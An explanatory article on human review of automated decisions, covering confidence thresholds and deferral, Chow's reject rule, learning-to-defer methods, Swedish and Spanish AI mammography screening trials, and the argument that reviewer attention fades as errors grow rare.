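# Human review of uncertain automated decisions: scale, reviewer attention and training on reviewed cases

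## How uncertain automated decisions are sent to human reviewers

In human-in-the-loop review, a person confirms, changes or makes some of an automated system's decisions. Most commonly, the system decides the cases where its confidence is high and passes the rest to a human reviewer. Statistical agencies code survey answers this way, and social media companies use it to moderate posts. Human review is slow and expensive, so organizations hope that a small staff can correct most of the system's mistakes by reviewing only the cases where mistakes are likely. The results depend largely on how well the system identifies those cases and on what the reviewers do with them.

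The US Bureau of Labor Statistics, the federal agency that counts workplace injuries, has run a system of this kind since its 2014 survey. Employers describe each injury in their own words, and *OSS in the Federal Statistical System* (Oh, 2024) reports that the agency receives more than 200,000 descriptions a year. Each description must be converted into numeric codes before the injuries can be counted. *Autocoding the Survey of Occupational Injuries and Illnesses*, by Alexander Measure, gives the example of a sanitation worker who slipped while mopping a gym floor and fractured an arm. The codes are 37-2011 for the occupation (janitor), 111 for the nature of the injury (fracture) and 420 for the part of the body (arm), with two more for the fall and the floor. People assigned all the codes until 2014, when software took over 26% of the occupation codes. By 2019 software assigned about 85%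 of all codes, according to the bureau's *Automated Coding of Injury and Illness Data*.

### From the written report to the training label

The janitor's report enters the system as text. A model computes a probability for every code it could assign and picks the most likely one. The bureau trained the model on reports that people had already coded, more than 1.3 million of them by the time of *Deep neural networks for worker injury autocoding* (Measure, 2017). The model's pick is the decision, and its probability is the confidence score, the system's estimate of how likely the decision is to be right. The bureau compares this score with a threshold, which it chose by testing values on 1,000 reports that experts had coded afresh. The software's code stands if the score is above the threshold, and the case goes to a person if it is below, which is called deferral. The bureau makes this comparison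 for each code, so the software may code the fractured arm and leave the job title to a human coder. Measure mentions the job title "firefighter/paramedic", which fits two occupation codes and has no obvious answer.

Coverage is the share of cases the system decides alone; the remainder is the deferral rate. Coverage means little without the error rate among those same cases, which *GLiDE* (2026), a paper on a model for fast automated decisions, terms selective risk. For a threshold τ:

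$$\text{coverage}(\tau)=\frac{\text{cases scoring at least }\tau}{\text{all cases}},\qquad \text{selective risk}(\tau)=\frac{\text{wrong cases scoring at least }\tau}{\text{cases scoring at least }\tau}$$

Raising the threshold usually lowers coverage, and it should also lower risk if the confidence scores track accuracy. A system is well calibrated if its scores match its accuracy exactly, so that 90% of the decisions made with 90% confidence are right. *GLiDE* also distinguishes deferral from abstention, in which the model learns during training when to answer "I don't know". An operator can change a deferral threshold at any time, but changing how often a model abstains generally requires retraining it.

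Deferred cases wait in a queue. The wait does little harm in a statistical office, but it can matter a good deal on a social network, where people go on seeing a harmful post that the software wrongly kept until a reviewer gets to it. In *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, Lykouris and Weng (2024) model a platform that has to decide whether to keep each post up for now, whether to add it to the review queue, and when to have it reviewed. Common practice sets two thresholds on a post's estimated harmfulness. The software removes posts above the upper threshold, keeps those below the lower one and sends the rest to reviewers. Lykouris and Weng object that these thresholds stay fixed while the numbers of posts and available reviewers change, so the queue overflows at some hours, and at others reviewers have time for cases that never reach them.

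The reviewer then confirms the system's decision or changes it. This verdict settles the case and also becomes a label, a recorded answer from which the next version of the model can learn. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, says it uses every decision its reviewers make to train its technology. But a case that nobody reviews yields no label, and the software chooses which cases people review.

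The injury survey went round the whole loop during the pandemic. For 2020 the bureau had people code every report that mentioned "covid" or "corona", because such cases were new and there were so many of them. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Percent of SOII codes automatically assigned by survey year* shows the automatic share of occupation codes dropping from 90% to 65% in a year. The bureau then added Covid cases to the training material, and the automatic share of all codes rose to about 92% for 2021 and 2022. In 2023 it fell again, to 81%. The bureau had moved to a new edition of its injury classification, and some of its old labels did not map neatly onto the new codes. Occupation codes belong to a different classification and went on rising that year, from 83% to 89%, while codes for the nature of the injury fell from 95% to 72%. Coverage can go backwards, then, when the world changes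 or when the categories do. (It also tells nobody how many of the automatic codes were right.)

A newer system at the same agency codes the entries that households write in spending diaries, so that "joggers" and "linen trousers" both end up under pants and shorts. About half the records match a dictionary directly. A model predicts codes for others, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Autocoding open-ended text into item codes in the Consumer Expenditure Diary Survey* (2026) estimates that 10% to 20% of these will need human review. The bureau reports that coding is more than 70% faster and digitising the diaries costs 13% less, with no increase in misclassified items.

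### Uncertain cases, risky cases, every case, or a random few

"Human in the loop" can mean many things besides the review of uncertain automated decisions. Axios, in *"Humans in the loop" make AI work, for now*, found the phrase used for people who prompt an AI assistant, people who take over at key moments such as entering payment details, and people who check finished work. Writers also often confuse four kinds of review, which differ in why a case reaches a person.

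Decisions go to low-confidence review, the arrangement described so far, because of their score, and to high-risk review because of what a mistake would lead to. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026), a paper on software built around AI agents (programs that plan and carry out tasks), distinguishes actions that may need a person because they are irreversible from those that may need one because the agent has encountered something ambiguous. A system could be 99.9% confident that it should delete a database and still need somebody's permission. In practice, review queues tend to mix the two reasons. Meta sends people the posts its technology has trouble classifying, but then orders them by severity, by how fast they are spreading and by how likely they are to break the rules, so the posts at the head of the queue may not be borderline.

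When a person approves every action, the system does not select which ones to send for review. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, call this a gate, because no decision is made without the person's contribution, however routine the sign-off has become. They contrast it with a switch, where the system runs by default and a person can step in to stop or alter the result, and they would reserve "in the loop" for gates. A deferral queue can be either. The injury coders are a gate for the codes below the threshold. The moderators in Lykouris and Weng's model are a switch, because the software's verdict on a post is already in force while the post waits for review. Some coding agents ask for approval before each command, but *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) considers universal approval impossible by construction once an agent works through a long task by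 itself.

Random audit is mainly a form of measurement, and it selects cases regardless of their scores or stakes. *AI Assurance* (2026), a testing strategy for companies, recommends that, alongside using thresholds, people periodically review a representative sample of all outputs to find kinds of failure that the automatic scores do not yet detect. Measure similarly advises holding back some cases in the injury survey and continuing to reassess. An audit of decisions already in force comes too late to change them, but Baum and Laux point out that it can change how the system behaves afterwards.

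### A system that makes 100,000 decisions a day

Suppose a system makes 100,000 decisions a day and gets 3,000 of them wrong. It defers 5,000 cases to reviewers, and these contain 1,800 of the errors. The system decides the other 95,000 cases alone, so its coverage is 95%. It gets 1,200 of those wrong, a selective risk of about 1.3%. In the reviewers' queue, 36% of the decisions are wrong, compared with 3% of all decisions. This 36% is the prevalence, the share of cases in the queue that contain what the reviewer is looking for.

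The catch rate is the share of machine errors sent to reviewers that they correct. At a catch rate of 80%, reviewers correct 1,440 of the 1,800 errors in the queue and miss 360. Together with the 1,200 errors that no reviewer saw, 1,560 remain. At a catch rate of 40%, 2,280 remain. Reviewers also add errors through wrong overrides, in which they change a machine decision that was right. If they do this to 2% of the 3,200 correct cases in the queue, they add 64 errors.

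| | Catch rate 80% | Catch rate 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Errors that reviewers correct | 1,440 | 720 |
| Errors that reviewers see and miss | 360 | 1,080 |
| Errors that no reviewer sees | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| New errors from wrong overrides | 64 | 64 |
| Errors left at the end of the day | 1,624 | 2,344 |

Perfect reviewers would still leave 1,200 errors, since those cases never reach them.

The same staff would achieve almost nothing if the queue were filled at random. Five thousand random cases contain about 150 errors. At an 80% catch rate, reviewers correct 120 of them, but they also add 97 by wrongly overriding 2% of the 4,850 correct cases, so a day's work removes only 23 errors on balance. At a 40% catch rate, they would add more errors than they corrected. Random cases are still useful for estimating how many errors the review queue misses. A random sample of 1,000 from the 95,000 automatic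 decisions would contain 12 or 13 errors on average, which gives a rough but unbiased estimate of the 1,200 errors among them.

Reviewing every case may leave more errors than reviewing only some. If reviewers checked all 100,000 cases, caught 80% of the errors and wrongly overrode 2% of the correct decisions, they would miss 600 errors and add 1,940, for a total of 2,540. Reviewing only 5,000 cases left 1,624. This comparison assumes that people review the same way whether 3% or 36% of the decisions in their queue are wrong, which may not be true.

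### Where the disagreements lie

In this example, the number of errors corrected in a day depends on several things, and a low total isn't enough to tell which of them went wrong. If the 5,000 deferred cases had contained only 900 errors, reviewers who catch 80% of errors would correct 720, the same number that inattentive reviewers correct in the queue with more errors.

A system needs to send the right cases to human reviewers, and its overall accuracy is a poor guide to whether it does. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on clinical audits, with questions such as whether an intensive-care patient developed kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate, at 72.8% and 72.5%, but to meet the same 76% reliability target, GPT-5.4 needed human review of 39.2% of cases and Sonnet 5 needed it for 29.6%.

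Deferral assumes that human reviewers do better than the software. On the bureau's 1,000 recoded reports, Measure found that the software matched the experts' occupation code 74.3% of the time, while the ordinary human process matched it 68.3% of the time. That test covered all kinds of cases, though, and people may still be better on those that are hard for the software.

There also have to be enough reviewers. At three minutes a case, 5,000 cases a day take 250 hours, or about 36 people reviewing for seven hours each. Larger systems are much harder to staff. Lykouris and Weng cite Facebook's figures for spring 2023, when it had 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers.

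Whether to train a model on the reviewers' labels depends partly on how many of those labels are wrong. If reviewers catch 80% of the machine's errors, 424 of the day's 5,000 labels are wrong, or about 8%. If they catch 40%, 1,144 are wrong, or 23%, and nearly all of those are the machine's own errors, which it would then be trained on as confirmed answers. The right answer may also be in dispute. When the bureau's regional experts coded the same injury reports, pairs of them agreed only 70.4% of the time on average.

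There are four views of human review, three of which depend on how these questions are answered. Advocates of selective review hold that people should check only the few cases the machine is most likely to get wrong. Sceptics expect review to become a formality, and *LAAF* (2026), a framework for accountability in applications of language models, finds repeated warnings of "ceremonial sign-off" when reviewers are overloaded or the output is fluent enough. A third view is that anyone facing a serious decision is owed human review whatever the error rate, and lawyers often support it by citing the European Union's rule against decisions "based solely on automated processing". Others see review as a temporary stage, useful until the machine has learned enough to decide without it.

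Meta is now acting on something close to this last view. In *Transforming content enforcement with AI*, Meta (2026) announced in March that it would rely less on outside contractors to enforce its rules, provided that AI systems consistently outperformed the existing ones in tests. People still make the final decisions on appeals over disabled accounts and on reports to the police. Harrison Dupré's (2026) *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* reports that by November employees were telling the Guardian that the transition had been a "mess", with wrongful removals and teams cut to half their size. Meta replied that in its latest tests the systems made 13% fewer mistakes than humans and found 10% more violations.

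## The case for reviewing only the uncertain decisions

Supporters of selective review argue that an organization can pay for only so many hours of review, and that an hour spent on some cases corrects far more errors than an hour spent on others. In the example of 100,000 decisions a day, 5,000 reviews corrected 1,440 errors when the system picked the cases it was least confident about, and 120 when it picked them at random. This argument doesn't require trust in the system, since a system that makes more errors gives an organization more reason to direct reviewers to the cases where errors are most likely.

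The argument holds only if errors cluster in cases that somebody can identify beforehand. If a system with a 3% error rate were equally likely to be wrong on every case, reviewing a selected queue would catch no more errors, on average, than reviewing a random one of the same size. There is reason to expect clusters. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021), which surveys models that may decline to answer, distinguishes ambiguous cases from novel ones. In the injury survey, the job title "firefighter/paramedic" was ambiguous and the first Covid reports were novel. Low confidence is a natural sign of ambiguity but a less dependable sign of novelty, because a model can give a high confidence score to an unfamiliar case.

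### Chow's rule

The rule for choosing which cases to send to a person comes from machines that read business documents. C. K. Chow of the Burroughs Corporation published it in a 1957 paper, reprinted in *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (1977). The machine magnetized numerals printed in magnetic ink, and a read head turned each one into an electrical signal. Worn printing and noise in the device could distort the signal, so Chow let the system reject a character when the data were ambiguous. He assigned weights to each type of error, to rejections and to correct readings, then found the design with the lowest expected loss.

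In its simplest form, the rule assigns the same penalty to every error and a fixed penalty to every rejection. The machine should decide alone whenever its expected penalty for being wrong is below the penalty for a rejection. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example with two possible answers, in which the penalty is 1 for an error and 0.2 for a rejection. The machine should answer if it is more than 80% sure, and whether it is 88% or 96% sure makes no difference to that choice.

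When a person takes over the rejected case, the cost of a rejection has two parts, the price of the person's time and the expected cost of the person's own mistakes. Let *p* be the machine's confidence, *W* the cost of a wrong decision, *c* the cost of a review and *e* the chance that the reviewer gets the case wrong. Deferral is worthwhile when

$$(1-p)\,W \;>\; c+e\,W, \qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad p \;<\; 1-e-\frac{c}{W}.$$

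Suppose a wrong decision costs 200 dollars, a review costs 5 dollars and the reviewer errs 4% of the time. Review is then worthwhile when the machine's confidence is below 1 − 0.04 − 5/200, or 93.5%. If the machine decides a case with 90% confidence, the expected cost is 20 dollars. If the reviewer decides it, the expected cost is 13 dollars, made up of 5 for the review and 8 for possible mistakes, so deferring saves 7 dollars. With a reviewer who errs 20% of the time, the expected cost of review rises to 45 dollars and the machine should decide. The threshold for that reviewer is 77.5%.

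| Cost of a wrong decision | Cost of a review | Reviewer's error rate | Defer when confidence is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 | $5 | 4% | 93.5% |
| $200 | $5 | 20% | 77.5% |
| $50 | $5 | 4% | 86% |
| $2,000 | $5 | 4% | 95.75% |

The confidence threshold for review rises with the cost of a mistake, but only up to a limit. If the reviewer errs 4% of the time, the threshold can never pass 96%, even if a mistake costs a million dollars, because above that level of confidence the reviewer is more likely to be wrong than the machine. Anyone who wants a person to review every serious decision has to reject one of this argument's assumptions, most likely that the machine's confidence is accurate, that the reviewer's decision replaces the machine's, or that the only purpose of review is accuracy.

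The assumption about replacement often fails, since many reviewers see the machine's answer and then confirm or change it. Their error rate in that case depends on how often the machine is right. If *k* is the catch rate and *w* the rate of wrong overrides, the same comparison of costs gives

$$p \;<\; \frac{k-c/W}{k+w}.$$

With the same prices, reviewers who catch 80% of errors and wrongly override 2% of correct decisions should get the cases where the system's confidence is below 94.5%. If their catch rate drops to 40%, they should get only those below 89.3%. An organization that responds to inattention by sending reviewers more cases therefore moves the threshold in the wrong direction, unless the extra cases make them more attentive.

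Chow returned to the subject in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), which relates the share of cases a system rejects to the share it gets wrong. Suppose an operator raises the threshold from 90% to 91%. The newly deferred cases all have scores between those two figures, so if the scores are accurate, the machine would have got 90 to 100 of every thousand wrong. Raising the threshold from 98% to 99% catches only 10 to 20 errors per thousand cases. Reviewing a thousand cases costs 5,000 dollars in either range, but even perfect reviewers would prevent only about 2,000 to 4,000 dollars of harm in the upper range, compared with 18,000 to 20,000 in the lower one. The main economic argument for selective review is that each further step towards reviewing everything costs the same per case but prevents less harm.

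Adding up the slices also gives the machine's overall error rate from its scores alone, without anybody checking an answer, so a lot depends on the scores being accurate. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes separate thresholds for different classes of case. Chow's rule requires slightly less than perfect calibration, because a score only has to fall on the correct side of the threshold. If the threshold is 93.5%, a system that reports 99% when it should report 96% does no damage, but one that reports 95% when it should report 80% keeps cases it ought to defer. Whether current models make that second mistake has to be measured.

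### Learning to defer

The calculation above assumes that the reviewer has the same error rate for every case. But reviewers know some subjects better than others, and cases where the model is uncertain may be hard for them too. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, proposed training a model to account for the reviewer's strengths and weaknesses, and called this learning to defer.

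Their example is a model that looks for melanoma, a skin cancer, and can pass a patient to a doctor, who has further tests available. The model is poor at recognizing melanomas without pigment and learns to pass those cases on. If the doctor is even worse at recognizing them, the model should decide despite its uncertainty. It should pass on cases of illnesses the doctor knows well more readily than its own uncertainty alone would justify. Madras and colleagues proved that the older approach, which includes the 93.5% threshold, is a special case of theirs in which the person's expected loss is the same on every case.

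The researchers had trouble obtaining data on real people's decisions, so they simulated reviewers on partly artificial data. One kind of simulated reviewer was accurate and had information that the model lacked, another was strongly biased, and a third was inconsistent, making more mistakes on some groups of people than on others. Learning to defer made the whole system's decisions fairer or more accurate with all three kinds of reviewer. The simulations were a reasonable test of the mathematics, but they did not account for how a real reviewer might react to the queue.

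Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, gave the problem the form that most later work uses. A classifier *h* chooses an answer for case *x*, and a second function *r*, the rejector, equals 1 if the case goes to the reviewer and 0 if the machine keeps it. With *y* as the true answer and *m* as the reviewer's answer, the combined loss is

$$L(h,r)=\mathbb{E}\big[\underbrace{\mathbb{1}[h(x)\neq y]\;\mathbb{1}[r(x)=0]}_{\text{machine decides and is wrong}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{1}[m\neq y]\;\mathbb{1}[r(x)=1]}_{\text{reviewer decides and is wrong}}\big].$$

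Each indicator 𝟙 is 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise, so the loss is simply the error rate of the machine and the reviewer together. The best possible classifier picks the most probable answer, and the best possible rejector compares two chances of being right:

$$\text{defer when}\quad \Pr(m=y\mid x)\;\ge\;\max_{y'}\Pr(y'\mid x).$$

A case goes to the reviewer when the reviewer is at least as likely as the machine to get that particular case right. This version treats review as free, but Mozannar and Sontag also allow for a charge per review. With a charge of 5 dollars, the earlier calculation applies again, and the reviewer must be at least 2.5 percentage points more likely than the machine to be right.

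Minimizing the combined loss is computationally hard, so Mozannar and Sontag train the model on a surrogate loss, a substitute that is easier to minimize and leads to the same optimal rule. The model produces one score for each possible answer and one for deferral, and the softmax function turns these scores into shares that add up to 100%. On each training example, training raises the share of the correct answer. It also raises the deferral share if the reviewer got that example right, and lowers it if the reviewer got it wrong. After many examples, the deferral share is high on the kinds of case that the reviewer handles well and the model does not. The model then chooses the option with the largest share.

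Mozannar and Sontag's proof gives the shares that perfect training would reach. Suppose the machine's best answer has a 70% chance of being right and the reviewer has a 90% chance. Dividing both figures by 1.9 (1 plus the reviewer's chance) gives 37% for the answer and 47% for deferral, so the case goes to the reviewer. If the reviewer's chance is only 60%, the divisor is 1.6 and the shares are 44% and 37.5%, so the machine decides.

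Training the classifier and the deferral rule together helps when the model is too simple, or has too few examples, to learn everything. Joint training can then sacrifice accuracy on cases the reviewer handles well to improve it on the rest. Mozannar and Sontag compared this with training a classifier and a model of the reviewer separately, then deferring to whichever is more confident. With 2,000 training images and a simulated reviewer who knew five of the ten classes, joint training reached 70.1% accuracy and separate training 62.3%. With more data, the gap averaged about one percentage point across simulated reviewers of varying ability.

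Their most realistic test used small photographs of ten kinds of object, and they simulated an average person by drawing from the answers that crowdworkers had given for each picture. The simulated person was right 95.2% of the time alone, and the jointly trained system, which included that person, was right 96.3% of the time. The machine decided 52% of the images and got 99.2% of those right, so the person must have been right on about 93% of the rest. The images that the machine passed to the person were therefore harder than average for people too, and a manager who estimated *e* from ordinary cases would have underestimated it.

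The separately trained system was right 95.1% of the time, no better than the person alone, but it decided 79% of the images itself and so needed less than half as many reviews as the jointly trained system. Which system is better depends on what errors and reviews cost. If an error costs 200 dollars and a review costs 5 dollars, joint training saves 2.40 dollars per image in errors and adds 1.39 dollars in reviews. At the same error cost, the separately trained system becomes cheaper if a review costs more than about 8.60 dollars.

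Another experiment by Mozannar and Sontag suggests that testing the machine and the reviewers separately can miss unfairness in the combined system. The task was to label tweets as hateful, offensive or neither. They measured how much more often harmless tweets in African-American English were wrongly flagged than other harmless tweets. The difference was 0.226 for the machine alone and 0.03 for a simulated reviewer who was equally accurate on both groups. When the two worked together under the separately trained deferral rule, the difference rose to 0.449, about twice that of the machine alone. Deferral can be designed to improve fairness, as Madras and colleagues argued, but deferring to a fair reviewer does not guarantee it.

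These methods need examples of the reviewers' past decisions and the right answers. Most of them assume that a reviewer's accuracy stays the same all day, but *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) uses a simulated reviewer whose accuracy varies as the reviewer tires.

### A Swedish trial of single and double reading

The strongest field evidence for concentrating human attention comes from breast cancer screening. In most European programmes two radiologists read every mammogram, although only about six women in a thousand have a cancer that the radiologists can find. Radiologists are scarce, and most of the mammograms they read are from healthy women.

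The MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites in southwest Sweden to mammography screening with or without AI between April 2021 and December 2022. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the AI group, a system called Transpara scored each mammogram for risk, then one radiologist read the low-risk examinations and two read the high-risk ones. The system also marked suspicious areas on the images for the radiologists.

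*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the workload and the cancers found at screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) added the interval cancers, which screening did not detect and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years. Sensitivity is the share of all these cancers that screening detected, and specificity is the share of women without cancer whom it cleared.

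| | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled for further tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers detected at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

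Radiologists in the AI-supported group did 44.2% fewer readings than those following standard practice and found 29% more cancers. Beyond one reading for each woman, the AI-supported group needed about 8,200 more, compared with nearly 57,000 under standard practice. The increase in detection is unlikely to be due to chance (95% confidence interval 9% to 51%). Recalls rose slightly, but the rise was not statistically significant. These results strongly support the view that spreading attention evenly wastes it.

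The result for interval cancers is weaker than some reports suggest. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) describes a 12% reduction. Gommers and colleagues give a confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.18 for the ratio between the groups, so the true effect could be anything from a fall of about a third to a rise of nearly a fifth. They set out to show that AI-supported screening was at most 20% worse on this measure, and narrowly did. The AI-supported group also had fewer interval cancers that were invasive (75 against 89) or large (38 against 48), but they present these figures only as description.

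The difference in total cancers between the two groups further complicates the sensitivity figures. Doctors diagnosed 420 cancers in the AI-supported group and 355 in the control group, during screening and the interval that followed. The AI-supported group had 76 more cancers found at screening and 11 fewer interval cancers. Random assignment should have put roughly equal numbers of cancers in each group. Some of the 65 extra cases may be due to chance, and others are probably cancers that in the control group will be found in a later screening round or will never cause harm. Finding cancers early is the purpose of screening, so this is not an objection to the trial, but not all the extra detections can be counted as cancers that screening would otherwise have missed and that would have been diagnosed within two years.

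In MASAI, the AI also both determined how many radiologists read each mammogram and marked the images to show them where to look. The comparison therefore can't separate the gain from moving second readings to high-risk examinations from the gain due to the marks. The sorting clearly reduced the number of readings, but the extra cancers detected might be due more to the marks, which could also have been used with double reading. An arm in which two radiologists read every mammogram with the marks would have separated the effects.

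A radiologist read every mammogram, so the AI never decided a case alone and coverage, the share of cases decided automatically, was zero. Gommers, quoted by ecancer, said that the study "does not support replacing healthcare professionals with AI". The trial does support the claim that AI can decide which cases need a second human reader. Operators of automated systems usually want a broader conclusion, that most cases need no human review.

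### A Spanish trial that left low-risk mammograms unread

The AITIC trial in Spain, led by Esperanza Elías-Cabot of the Reina Sofía University Hospital in Córdoba, tested the bolder arrangement. Under the AI strategy, examinations that the software classified as low-risk counted as normal without a radiologist reading them, and two radiologists read each of the others with the AI's help. *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026) reports on 31,301 women screened between March 2022 and January 2024. Allegretto, in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, reports that the trial used the same version of Transpara as the Swedish trial and that radiologists read about a third of the examinations.

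In this paired trial, every woman's examination went through both the AI strategy and standard double reading. The pairing made the comparison precise, because both strategies were tested on the same cancers. It also protected the women, because radiologists doing the standard double reading still read the mammograms that the AI strategy left unread.

The AI strategy reduced the radiologists' workload by 63.6%. It also raised the cancer detection rate from 6.3 to 7.3 per thousand women, an increase of 15.2% (confidence interval 6.6% to 24.4%). Any cancers that radiologists would have found in the low-risk examinations were more than offset by the extra cancers found in the examinations they did read. This directly supports the claim that the cases worth a person's time can be identified in advance.

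But recalls rose by 14.8% (confidence interval 9.0% to 20.6%), from 4.8% of women to 5.5%, and the trial did not show that the AI strategy was non-inferior on this measure. For every thousand women screened, that is about seven more recalls and one more cancer found. Some programmes would gladly accept this, since standard reading already led to roughly seven or eight women being recalled for each cancer detected. The extra recalls still mean more tests for women and more work for the radiologists who carry them out.

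The average combines different results for two kinds of imaging. With ordinary digital mammography, the AI strategy found 1.6 more cancers per thousand women, and the recall rate rose by 1.3 percentage points. With digital breast tomosynthesis, which builds up a layered image of the breast, detection and recall both stayed about the same while the workload fell by 65.5%. The tomosynthesis result is therefore the clearer demonstration of selective review. Although the extra cancers found with mammography were real, that result looks more like a shift towards recalling women on weaker suspicion.

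AITIC's main outcomes were workload, detection and recalls. A cancer that both strategies missed does not affect any of them, so they cannot provide the check on missed cancers that interval cancers provided in Sweden. This matters more in AITIC because some examinations went unread, and a cancer missed in one of those would have no second chance of being detected until the next screening round.

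### Risk scores and confidence scores

Both trials sorted mammograms by the risk of cancer, while Chow's rule is usually described as sorting by uncertainty. These two methods can produce opposite rankings. For example, a mammogram with an unmistakable tumour has a very high risk but very little uncertainty, so a machine using only confidence would recall the woman without human review. In both trials, two radiologists read such mammograms.

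In breast cancer screening, choosing examinations for review by their risk of cancer is similar to choosing them by uncertainty. Only about 30% of the women whom radiologists recalled in MASAI's AI-supported group had cancer, so the examinations on which a machine could be nearly certain of cancer must be few. For almost all the others, a higher risk of cancer also means more uncertainty about whether the woman is healthy.

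Weighting errors unequally brings the two orders closer still. Chow's original weights allowed for this, and missing a cancer is far worse than recalling a healthy woman. Suppose, for illustration, that a missed cancer counts as a loss of 100,000 dollars and a reading costs 10 dollars. Ignoring the radiologist's own mistakes, it is worth reading any mammogram with more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of cancer. A system that was 99.9% sure that a woman was healthy would still have to defer. Which cases count as "uncertain" depends largely on the dollar figures chosen, and with these figures they include many that most people would call certain.

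The trials are therefore weaker evidence about systems with clear cases at both ends of the scale. On a social network, many posts obviously break the rules and many more obviously do not. Sorting by risk would fill the front of the queue with obvious violations, while sorting by confidence would fill it with borderline posts. Evidence that sorting by risk works on mammograms does not establish that sorting by confidence works on posts. Neither trial tested whether a machine's stated confidence predicts its mistakes.

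The MASAI reviewers were also unusual because they were moderately to highly experienced radiologists in a national programme that already had trained readers, standard procedures and a way of learning about missed cancers. The trial used one AI system and one type of mammography device in one country. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues, 2026) pooled studies published up to the end of 2025, before the interval-cancer results and AITIC appeared. It concluded that the evidence supported AI for triage and as a second reader in organised screening, but not as an autonomous replacement for the radiologist.

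The figures from Ciurescu and colleagues also give a reason not to copy a threshold from one programme to another. They measured how well each AI system, working alone, ranked women with cancer above women without it, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The average was 0.89, but they estimated that it could be anywhere from 0.73 to 0.96 in a new setting. At the lower end of that range, many more cancers would be among the examinations that nobody reads. They recommend testing a system locally before relying on it.

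### Readings saved and hours saved

Reducing the number of readings can also save only a small share of radiologists' total work. Hovda, Holen and Hofvind (2026), in *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI*, collected figures from all 16 breast centres in Norway's screening programme. The median reading took 25 seconds. Reading mammograms took 6.5 person-years in 2024, or 9% of the work of the centres' 70.7 full-time radiologist positions. Replacing one of the two readers with AI would halve that share to 4.5%.

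Hovda and colleagues allow an hour of a radiologist's time for each recall, against a minute for each reading. If the recall rate rose from 3.2% to 5.5%, recall work would grow by 4.6 person-years, from 6.2 to 10.8, which is more than the 3.3 person-years that the AI would save. The cost of deferral in Chow's rule therefore has to include recall work, because an estimate based on reading time alone would leave out most of the cost.

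AITIC's increase in recalls was much smaller than that. If Norway saw the same proportional changes as the Spanish trial, it would save about 4.1 person-years of reading and spend about 0.9 more on recalls, for a net saving of roughly 3.2. That is under 5% of the radiologists' time, even though the arrangement removes almost two thirds of the readings. The actual saving may be smaller still, because the low-risk mammograms it removes are probably the quickest to read.

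## The case that human review becomes a formality, and the case for requiring it anyway

The economic case for selective review treats the catch rate as a property of the reviewers, who correct 80% of errors, or 40%, whatever system they are checking. Sceptics think the catch rate depends on the system and falls as the system improves. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The better a system gets, the rarer errors become among the decisions that people check.
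2. The rarer the errors, the more checking a reviewer has to do to find one.
3. Reviewers who seldom find anything check less carefully.
4. As a system gets better, organizations give it more decisions and more serious ones, and they point to the reviewers as the safeguard.
5. Review is therefore weakest when organizations depend on it most.

If a careful check takes three minutes and 36% of the cases in a queue are wrong, a reviewer who misses nothing finds an error about every eight minutes. At 3%, an error turns up about every 100 minutes, and at 0.3%, about every 17 hours, or more than two working days. A reviewer who approved everything in that last queue without checking would be right 99.7% of the time.

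Weaker review can still leave fewer errors if the system improves. If reviewers check every decision of a system that makes 3,000 errors a day and catch 80% of them, 600 remain. If a better system makes 300 errors a day and reviewers catch only 20%, 240 remain. Weaker review becomes alarming when organizations hand over more serious decisions to the system because they believe somebody is checking.

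### Bainbridge's control rooms

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, set out the main parts of the argument in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about controlling industrial plants. Designers automate what they can and leave the operator to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails. Bainbridge cited vigilance experiments to argue that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Some managers made operators keep a log to keep them attentive, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

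Taking over is also difficult, because skills fade without practice. An experienced operator who has only been monitoring may handle the plant like a beginner when something has already gone wrong. Operators in Bainbridge's time had learned by running plants by hand, but their successors would not have. The most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, might therefore need the most spending on training.

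Even an attentive operator would struggle to judge whether an automatic system is doing its job well when the company installed it because it does that job better than the operator. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". The injury coders at the Bureau of Labor Statistics would be in a similar position if they had to check all the software's occupation codes, because the software agreed with the experts more often than the ordinary human process did.

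The half-hour limit applies less clearly to a deferral queue, where a new case arrives every few minutes and many of the machine's answers are wrong. An organization can also partly control how rare errors are in the queue. Suppose a system that makes 100,000 decisions a day improves from 3,000 errors to 300, and its confidence scores still place 60% of the errors in the queue. If the queue stays at 5,000 cases, only 3.6% of them are wrong. If the organization can cut the queue to 500 cases without losing any of those 180 errors, the figure returns to 36%. Selective review can therefore avoid the problem the sceptics describe, provided that the confidence scores remain informative as errors become rare. An organization that requires approval of every action can't shrink its queue in this way.

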